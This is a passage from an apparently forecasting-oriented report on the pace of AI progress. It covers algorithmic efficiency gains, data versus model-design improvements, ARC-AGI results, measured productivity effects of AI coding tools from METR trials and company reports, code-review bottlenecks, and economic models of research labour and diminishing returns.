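Algorithms may improve more slowly if compute stops growing, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. The clearest example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can compare all the words in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to runs of about 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

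The gap widens because the two designs follow different scaling laws. For each, loss above an unavoidable minimum is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and a is larger for the transformer. Suppose a is 0.09 for the transformer and 0.06 for the LSTM (the LSTM figure is invented). To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.09/0.06), or C^1.5. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.5, so a run 100 times larger makes the advantage ten times larger without any further invention.

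Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The move to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, added another factor of 3.7 at this scale. Everything else they examined added only a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. At 10^16 operations, the total gain was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in a decade. These figures leave out better data and most post-training, and the large ones are based on experiments with models of under 30 million parameters.

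They also found that the changes separating their LSTM from a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain together, whereas multiplying the gains from testing each change alone implied 21.7-fold. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Given the LSTM result, multiplying a year's worth of these improvements would probably overstate the year's progress.

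Whether measured efficiency improves at all can depend on the baseline. The mixture-of-experts design gives a roughly constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer. If a developer adopts it once and then keeps training larger models, efficiency stops improving relative to ordinary transformers but keeps growing by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs.

A company can measure what better algorithms would add without more compute by testing its new methods at last year's scale. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear about three times as efficient. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed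 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a 2.5-fold gain at constant compute.

If that were the real rate, the 7.4-year wait with no growth in training compute would become 8.9 years. At the 1.3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs, it would be about 30 years. The 30-year figure is too high, because today's runs are already large and a new method that needs scale would help immediately. But nobody outside the companies knows which rate applies, and published results from Davidson's test on real models would help forecasters more than almost any other measurement. The same uncertainty makes runaway progress on fixed hardware harder to predict.

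### Better data or better models

Estimates of "algorithmic efficiency" usually count better training data as well as better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. They paired published recipes for building and training a model with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on these combinations using up to 10^19 operations. A 2019 recipe with 2025 data shows what better data adds, and a 2025 recipe with 2019 data shows what better model design adds.

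Because they were changing the data, they couldn't fairly compare losses on a single text, so they used scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 operations, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Data alone contributed about 1.5-fold a year and models 1.24-fold.

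The data changed a great deal in those years. In 2019 the researchers' dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 public datasets drew on far more of the web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out text that improves a model. AI companies also pay people to write and label examples. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

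Patel and Han doubt that the same ratio holds for the largest models. A small model can store little of its training text, so careful selection helps it more. A large model can learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering may mean training it on the same material many times. Much work on model design has also gone into keeping very large runs stable and fast enough to finish, and the benefits of that work barely show up in an experiment at 10^19 operations. The result is good evidence that forecasts should treat data separately, but weak evidence for how much weight to give it at the frontier.

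Separating data improvements from better model designs matters because the two can run out at different times. Filtering can improve existing web data only so much, and after that developers need synthetic data, new human work or tasks that a computer can check. If those are poor substitutes, pretraining efficiency could improve more slowly even while researchers keep finding better model designs.

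### Whether cheap compute slows the search for ideas

The argument for delay is that cheap compute draws effort away from better algorithms, whereas the report so far has treated the two as complements. If a company can get a better model by buying chips, it has less reason to look for a better idea, and researchers who want jobs and publications will work on whatever scales. If AGI needs an idea that nobody is looking for, cheap hardware could postpone it.

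People sometimes cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, on both sides of this question. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building human knowledge into programs helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better. Sutton concluded that the hand-built approaches had slowed the field down. On his account, cheap compute speeds up AI partly by ending unproductive research, so a fall in the variety of ideas isn't necessarily a loss.

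Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems still contained a lot of human design. Convolutional networks, for example, recognise an object wherever it appears in an image because people designed them to. The later measurements partly support both Sutton and Brooks. The largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the transformer, a general design whose advantage grew with compute, as Sutton would expect. But people had to invent the transformer, and Patel and Han's 12-fold gain came from people working out what data to train a model on.

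Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a different danger in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors handled the calculations badly, even though researchers had worked out much of the theory by the 1980s. Hooker points out that a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. She worried that chips designed for today's neural networks would make other approaches relatively more expensive to try.

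Falling prices still help unfashionable methods in absolute terms. If a method runs 100 times less efficiently on AI chips than a transformer, and the world's stock of computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, then in just under four years a researcher with a constant share of that stock can run the method at the scale available to transformers today. But its supporters have to persuade someone to pay for it while transformers move further ahead. Cheap compute also lets more people take part. Thirty-six contributors set the records in the NanoGPT speedrun, and a student can now afford to match GPT-2.

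Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they were buying more compute every year. If compute had stayed scarce, developers would have had more incentive to look for methods that get the most out of small runs. The speedrun's contestants had that incentive, and they found a 31-fold gain. So cheap compute probably changes which ideas people find, and a long shortage would shift some of the search toward methods for small runs.

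That isn't enough for cheap compute to slow development overall. Suppose cheap compute raises the growth of training compute from 2.2-fold to fivefold a year. With scarce compute and threefold annual algorithmic progress, effective compute would have grown 6.6-fold a year. Cheap compute would leave developers worse off only if it cut algorithmic progress to below about 1.3-fold a year. None of the central estimates for frontier models is that low, even for years when compute grew very quickly. Scarcity would also make some good ideas harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

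### Chollet's claim and his own tests

These calculations only cover progress on the approach that developers already use. In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and was then at Google, said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI, probably by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement about large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other approaches.

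Neither reason is cheap hardware, though affordable chips made it possible to spend so much on one approach. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives some support to the complaint about secrecy. It concludes that a meaningful part of the gains in efficiency is specific to individual developers, and that technology may spread more slowly than people assume. Progress would presumably be faster if every company had the others' best methods, but investors pay for the research partly because a company might keep its advantage.

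Chollet's complaint about lost variety is easier to check, because he had designed a test for the ability he thought language models lacked. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this, and memorised knowledge helps little. According to Chollet's later report for ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, four years of scaling raised the scores of OpenAI's models only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024.

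In December 2024, six months after the interview, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He and his colleagues then released a harder test, and reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3 percent on it. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A third test came out in March 2026, in which the player faces unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best models scored below 1 percent at launch. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup, and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

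These scores are strong evidence against the idea that work on language models was a dead end for solving unfamiliar puzzles. They fit better with Chollet's view that scaling up pretraining wasn't enough, because the jump came from reasoning models, which can use extra compute on each puzzle. But those models were developed from the language models he blamed for the delay. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, in which case the years of scaling helped make reasoning training worthwhile.

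The scores can't show how quickly AI would have advanced if the money and talent had gone elsewhere. A different research programme might have solved ARC-AGI-1 in 2022 with a thousandth of the compute. High scores also don't amount to AGI. Developers know that these tests attract attention and can train for similar puzzles, and o3 had seen most of the public training examples for ARC-AGI-1. Results can also depend heavily on the software around the model, as the 30-point difference between setups on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

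A forecaster who takes the lost-variety argument seriously should assign it a probability rather than add a fixed delay to their forecast. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that AGI needs an approach the language-model boom has held back for years. They can move 10 percent of their probability to much later dates and leave the rest where it was. If they had put about 10 percent on each of the years around their median date, the median becomes roughly six months later.

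## Measure what programming languages and coding tools add

Researchers test ideas for better algorithms by writing programs, so tools that make programming easier should speed up algorithmic progress. How much they help depends on how much of the research is programming and which programming difficulties the tools remove.

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks divided the difficulty of building software into accidental and essential parts. The accidental part comes from programmers' tools, such as a clumsy language or a slow machine. The essential part comes from the problem itself, because someone has to decide exactly what the program should do, design parts that fit together and check that the design is right. Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, thought the essential part was the hard one.

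The most successful tools had removed accidental difficulty. Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because programmers no longer had to think about registers and bits. Time-sharing, which let programmers get results at once instead of submitting a job and waiting, brought a smaller gain. People also don't notice further improvement once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second. Brooks predicted that no single development would raise productivity tenfold within a decade. Even removing all accidental difficulty would not achieve that unless it took up more than nine-tenths of all effort.

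The effect of switching languages is usually smaller than that. In *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000), Lutz Prechelt examined 80 programs that students and volunteers had written to turn telephone numbers into words, all to the same specification. People who used the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl took at most half as long as those who used C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. Typical scripts used about twice as much memory as programs in C or C++. The differences between programmers using the same language were larger than the differences between languages. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the scripting programmers were volunteers who reported their own hours. The task also took hours rather than months, so it involved little of the design work that Brooks considered essential.

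### Why some tools opened a field and others did not

AI researchers have had excellent tools before without getting close to AGI. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT designed computers specifically to run Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold these Lisp machines in the 1980s. A programmer could stop a running program, inspect it, change it and carry on, which few other computers allowed. Many buyers used them to build expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. The market collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. Lisp machines made rules easier to write, but someone still had to find out what a doctor or an engineer knew and turn it into thousands of rules that didn't conflict.

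Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, had similar hopes for logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Its engineers built parallel computers and new languages for logic programming. The machines worked, but they didn't meet the planners' goal of conversing and reasoning like people.

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, had a much larger effect on AI. Until then, researchers who wanted to train a neural network on a graphics card generally had to express the calculation as a drawing task. CUDA let programmers write the calculation in an extended version of C, and Krizhevsky used CUDA to train AlexNet.

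Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each adjustable number would change the error. Before automatic differentiation, researchers often derived the formulas for this by hand for each new design and then programmed them. Mistakes could be hard to spot because the network might still learn, only less well. Libraries such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch derive the formulas from the code that makes the prediction, so a researcher can try a new design by changing a few lines.

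All of these tools removed accidental difficulty, but the work that remained differed by method. In expert systems, people still had to collect the knowledge, and had to start again with each new subject. In neural networks, the training procedure extracted the knowledge from data, so a researcher who saved a week of programming could use it for another experiment. A tool brings AGI closer only if the method it supports can reach AGI, or at least make further progress, with more experiments. Such methods are easier to identify in hindsight. In 2007 few researchers would have predicted that neural networks would succeed, and Nvidia was selling CUDA mainly for scientific computing.

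### How much a faster step speeds up the whole

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any sequence of steps. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the job takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, and the overall speedup is 1 divided by that fraction.

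If coding takes 40 percent of research time and becomes five times faster, research takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of its former time, which makes it 1.47 times as fast. If coding becomes instant, research is 1.67 times as fast. Going from fivefold to instant coding adds only about 13 percent because, once coding is five times faster, it takes only 12 percent of the researcher's time. Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain is the same calculation with 90 percent of the work becoming instant.

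The share p has to describe the work as it was before the tool. Amy Deng of METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with an AI agent that makes coding four times faster. Without the agent, the same output would have taken 16 hours of coding plus the four hours of meetings, so the researcher seems to be 2.5 times as productive. But if the researcher also spent half of each day coding before the agent arrived, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.6. The figures differ because the researcher now produces four times as much code alongside the same amount of other work, and 2.5 is right only if all that code is worth the time it would have taken by hand.

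### What happened when METR timed developers

Early experiments with AI coding tools found that programmers finished tasks 21 to 56 percent faster, but the tasks were artificial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested the tools on real work with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

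The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

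Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was available (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they had worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

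Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and several developers said the AI lacked undocumented knowledge about the project.

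Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. A developer starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might benefit a great deal from the same tools. The models tested are also long out of date. The finding most likely to last is that experienced developers working on their own projects couldn't tell whether AI was making them faster or slower.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect on speed. METR still believes that AI probably sped developers up more than it measured, because the developers and tasks that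 AI would help most were often missing from the trial.

Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

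Leaving even one task out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours, AI reduces the total work from 38 hours to 19.1, a speedup of about twofold. Without the long task, the measured speedup is about 1.05.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25 percent. The higher figures fit METR's explanation, but a forecaster can't use them as an upper limit because reanalysing the data can't recover the missing tasks.

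### What eight times as much code is worth

AI companies have measured output instead of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines its typical engineer added to the company's shared code per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added in May 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

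METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to convert the figure into labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. In the simplest economic model, output is proportional to the product of the square roots of code and other work, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

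Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much code as before. Under Amdahl's law, if coding was half the job and every experiment needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double research output, and nobody would have a reason to write more than twice as much code. So either extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, or much of it has little value.

Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If code is a poor replacement for other work (an elasticity of 0.5), people move their time elsewhere when coding gets faster. They would spend only 17 percent of their time coding and would need a 23-fold speedup per hour to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement (an elasticity of 2), they would spend 83 percent of their time coding and need only a 4.8-fold speedup for the same increase.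 Although the required speedups are very different, the uplift is almost the same, at 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

The result is more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to about 2. His best guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. That figure applies to Anthropic's researchers, and AI progress as a whole would speed up less.

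### What employees report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The estimate was for projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much low-value extra work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

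METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence, though it agreed for other reasons that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The March poll had a much larger sample, but its respondents still had to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

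METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed one.

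Even the value figures may be too high. METR's employees, who knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email responded, so those who did may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

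Deng analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven METR employees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and Deng compared this with the time the employees spent. The ratio of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to about 13 for another, who usually ran more than two agents at once. Deng treats these figures as a loose upper limit on productivity gains, because people chose which tasks to give the agent. For one employee, tasks they would not otherwise have done made up about 47 percent of the estimated time.

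A labour uplift of 1.4 to 2 is a reasonable starting point for a typical technical worker in early 2026. At Anthropic, Kwa's 2.5 is more plausible than the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold self-report. Neither estimate comes from a trial, so a forecast should leave some room for values outside the range.

### What the share of human work can tell a forecaster

Google says that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that developers then review it. The share was 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google also reports finishing one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. The migration is a good example of what agents can do, but such work is unusually repetitive and has a clear goal.

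In October 2026, Google DeepMind found that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work.

A forecaster can't tell from the 88 percent figure alone how much faster the work has become. Suppose each change used to take eight human hours, and 12 percent of changes now take none. If the other 88 percent each need one hour, the average falls from eight hours to 0.88, about a ninefold reduction. If they each need seven hours, the average falls only to 6.16, a 1.3-fold reduction. Reporting the hours of human work per change would be more useful than reporting the share of changes that involve a human.

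A few weeks after the report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark is compatible with the 88 percent figure, because AI could help in these ways while people still took part in most code changes. It is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that there had been no significant overall acceleration.

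### How a coding tool can slow research

AI coding tools can slow a team down most directly by creating more work for reviewers. A team might need five hours to write each change to its software and one hour to review it. An AI tool cuts writing to two hours, but review now takes two because the reviewer is reading code that nobody on the team wrote. The total falls from six hours to four. If reviewers then reject half of the changes and the team gets nothing from the rejected ones, each accepted change takes an average of eight hours, which is slower than the original six.

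Rejection rates that high occur in practice. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up existing software. Human reviewers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The accepted two cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 percent, so the run was still worthwhile. It used almost no human time until the review.

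Evidence from ordinary companies points to the same drawback. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Problems that grow quickly from a low base can still take less time than the tools save, so this doesn't establish that the companies became slower overall.

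Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Better review tools can therefore recover some of the speed that code-writing tools lose to slow human review. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts a similar problem across science, where researchers will need new ways to check many AI-generated ideas.

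Writing code faster can also produce bloated software. In METR's first trial, developers added 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. Some of those lines may have been useful tests or documentation, but other programmers have to read and maintain whatever stays in the project. In AI research, poor code can also waste compute. A team that is short of chips can run 20 percent fewer experiments if its new training code uses them 20 percent less efficiently, even if the code took less time to write.

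Often a tool speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck. A team that has chips for ten experiments a week, and can already write the code for twelve, can't run any more experiments when it codes twice as fast. It benefits only if people use the spare time well, perhaps by choosing better experiments or making each one use less compute. They may instead produce more proposals, dashboards and half-finished tools, which take up colleagues' attention. Anthropic says its employees now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

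### Whether AI tools can do the essential part

Brooks didn't expect AI to bring a tenfold gain in programming. In 1986, AI tools were mostly programs that followed hand-written rules, and he saw little in them that would help with design. Today's agents can do some of the work he called essential. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended tasks, which lack a clear specification, reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

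Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A judge model that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models can therefore help when a researcher is making a poor choice, but their suggestions are still usually worse than a researcher's good ones.

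Extending AI's help to this kind of work would speed up research more than making coding even faster. If AI made 80 percent of research five times faster, research as a whole would go 2.8 times faster, compared with 1.67 times for instant coding in the earlier example. Evidence that agents can choose good experiments should therefore change a forecast more than evidence that they write code faster.

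## Measure what more skilled developers add

Adding researchers also increases research labour, but doubling their number less than doubles progress, because they spend time coordinating, repeat one another's work and use up the easier discoveries. Good management can reduce coordination time and repeated work, but it can't make the remaining discoveries easier.

### Coordination

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. One reason is that newcomers need training from the people who know the project. Suppose five developers have one month of work left, and their manager adds five more. The newcomers spend their first month learning and take up half of the original developers' time. Half the work then remains, and ten people finish it in another quarter of a month, so the project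 takes 1.25 months instead of one. With six months of work left, the same hires would cut the time to 3.75 months. A forecaster who expects AGI to be years away should therefore expect new hires to speed up the work.

Communication takes up working time for as long as a team works together. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. If each pair needs half an hour a week to stay informed, five people working 40 hours each lose two hours per person and have 190 hours left in total. Fifty people lose 24.5 hours each and have 775 hours left, about four times as much with ten times the staff. Forty people would have more time left than fifty, 820 hours.

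Companies avoid most of this by dividing people into teams. Ten teams of five, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 145 links instead of 1,225. But people then know less about what the other teams are doing, and two teams may work on the same idea.

### Duplicated effort

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls this loss "stepping on toes". It can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent. AI companies race too, and keep many of their methods secret, so several may pay for the same discovery. A thousand extra researchers who share their results should therefore contribute more to progress than the same number spread across competing companies.

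Some duplication is worthwhile because research often fails. If one team has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem within a year, the chance that at least one of two independent teams solves it is 36 percent. With ten independent teams, the chance is 89 percent, so ten times the effort makes success about 4.5 times as likely.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Economists usually write its research equation as

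Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which Cunningham and colleagues take to be algorithmic efficiency when they apply the equation to AI. Ȧ is how fast A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how well the efforts of people working at the same time add up. It would be 1 if no effort were lost, but duplicated work brings it below 1.

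The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above zero, earlier ideas make researchers more productive. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) calls this "standing on shoulders". If φ is below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore slows whenever φ is below 1, even if earlier ideas help a great deal.

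With λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^0.5, or 1.41. An improvement that would have taken a year then takes about eight and a half months. Increasing the workforce tenfold multiplies the flow by 3.2.

The gain in percentage growth from hiring fades as A rises, so steady progress requires continual hiring. If λ and φ are both 0.5 and nothing else limits research, a workforce that doubles every year keeps efficiency doubling every year. If hiring stops, efficiency reaches 4.2 times today's level after three years, instead of eight times. If the workforce doubles overnight and then returns to its usual growth, efficiency reaches eight times today's level after 2.4 years instead of three.

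That last gain has an upper limit. If a field's workforce doubles every year, an extra doubling gives it the workforce it would have had a year later anyway, so it can't bring any level of efficiency forward by more than a year, whatever the exponents are.

### Chips needed ever more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density still doubled about every two years because companies kept adding researchers. It doubled roughly 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

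Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant percentage growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so doubling density again unsurprisingly took more people than the first doubling. Each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. Bloom and colleagues conceded in their 2017 working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for a forecast based on how many more doublings of effective compute AGI needs.

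New methods might make up for the decline in old ones. Bloom and colleagues checked for this across the whole American economy and found that new industries had not been enough to keep research productivity constant. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by more than 40 percent.

The same decline probably applies to AI. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year while the number of researchers doubled, each doubling of efficiency needed about 55 percent more researchers than the last. If the number of researchers grew only 1.5-fold a year, the increase was 29 percent. Both figures are higher than the 14 percent for chips, and they leave out the growth in experimental compute, which also helped improve efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms that find diminishing returns when AI's own help with research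 is left out. The rate is uncertain because nobody has a good count of AI researchers and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

### When a field publishes too much

Having more researchers might also make good ideas harder to notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They argue that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, no single one can gather attention.

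In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when it published 100,000. Across all fields, the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year as fields grew. Chu and Evans counted a paper as highly disruptive if it ranked in the top 5 percent on a measure of whether later work builds on it instead of its predecessors. The share of new papers that qualified fell from 8.8 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.6 percent in fields with 100,000.

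Those percentages imply 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the smaller field and 600 in the larger one. The larger field published a hundred times as many papers but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.4. Most of the increase came by the time a field reached 10,000 papers a year, 360 of them highly disruptive. The data suggest steeply diminishing returns, but they don't show that larger fields produce fewer new ideas. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, and Chu and Evans couldn't rule out other causes.

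Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest fields in the paper's data, yet deep learning spread through it quickly. A blog post about the paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests this happened because small groups can check for themselves whether a new tool works. An AI company can test a little-known idea by training a small model and seeing whether the loss falls. Ideas that need a very large training run, or a different approach to AI altogether, are harder to check this way and more likely to go unnoticed.

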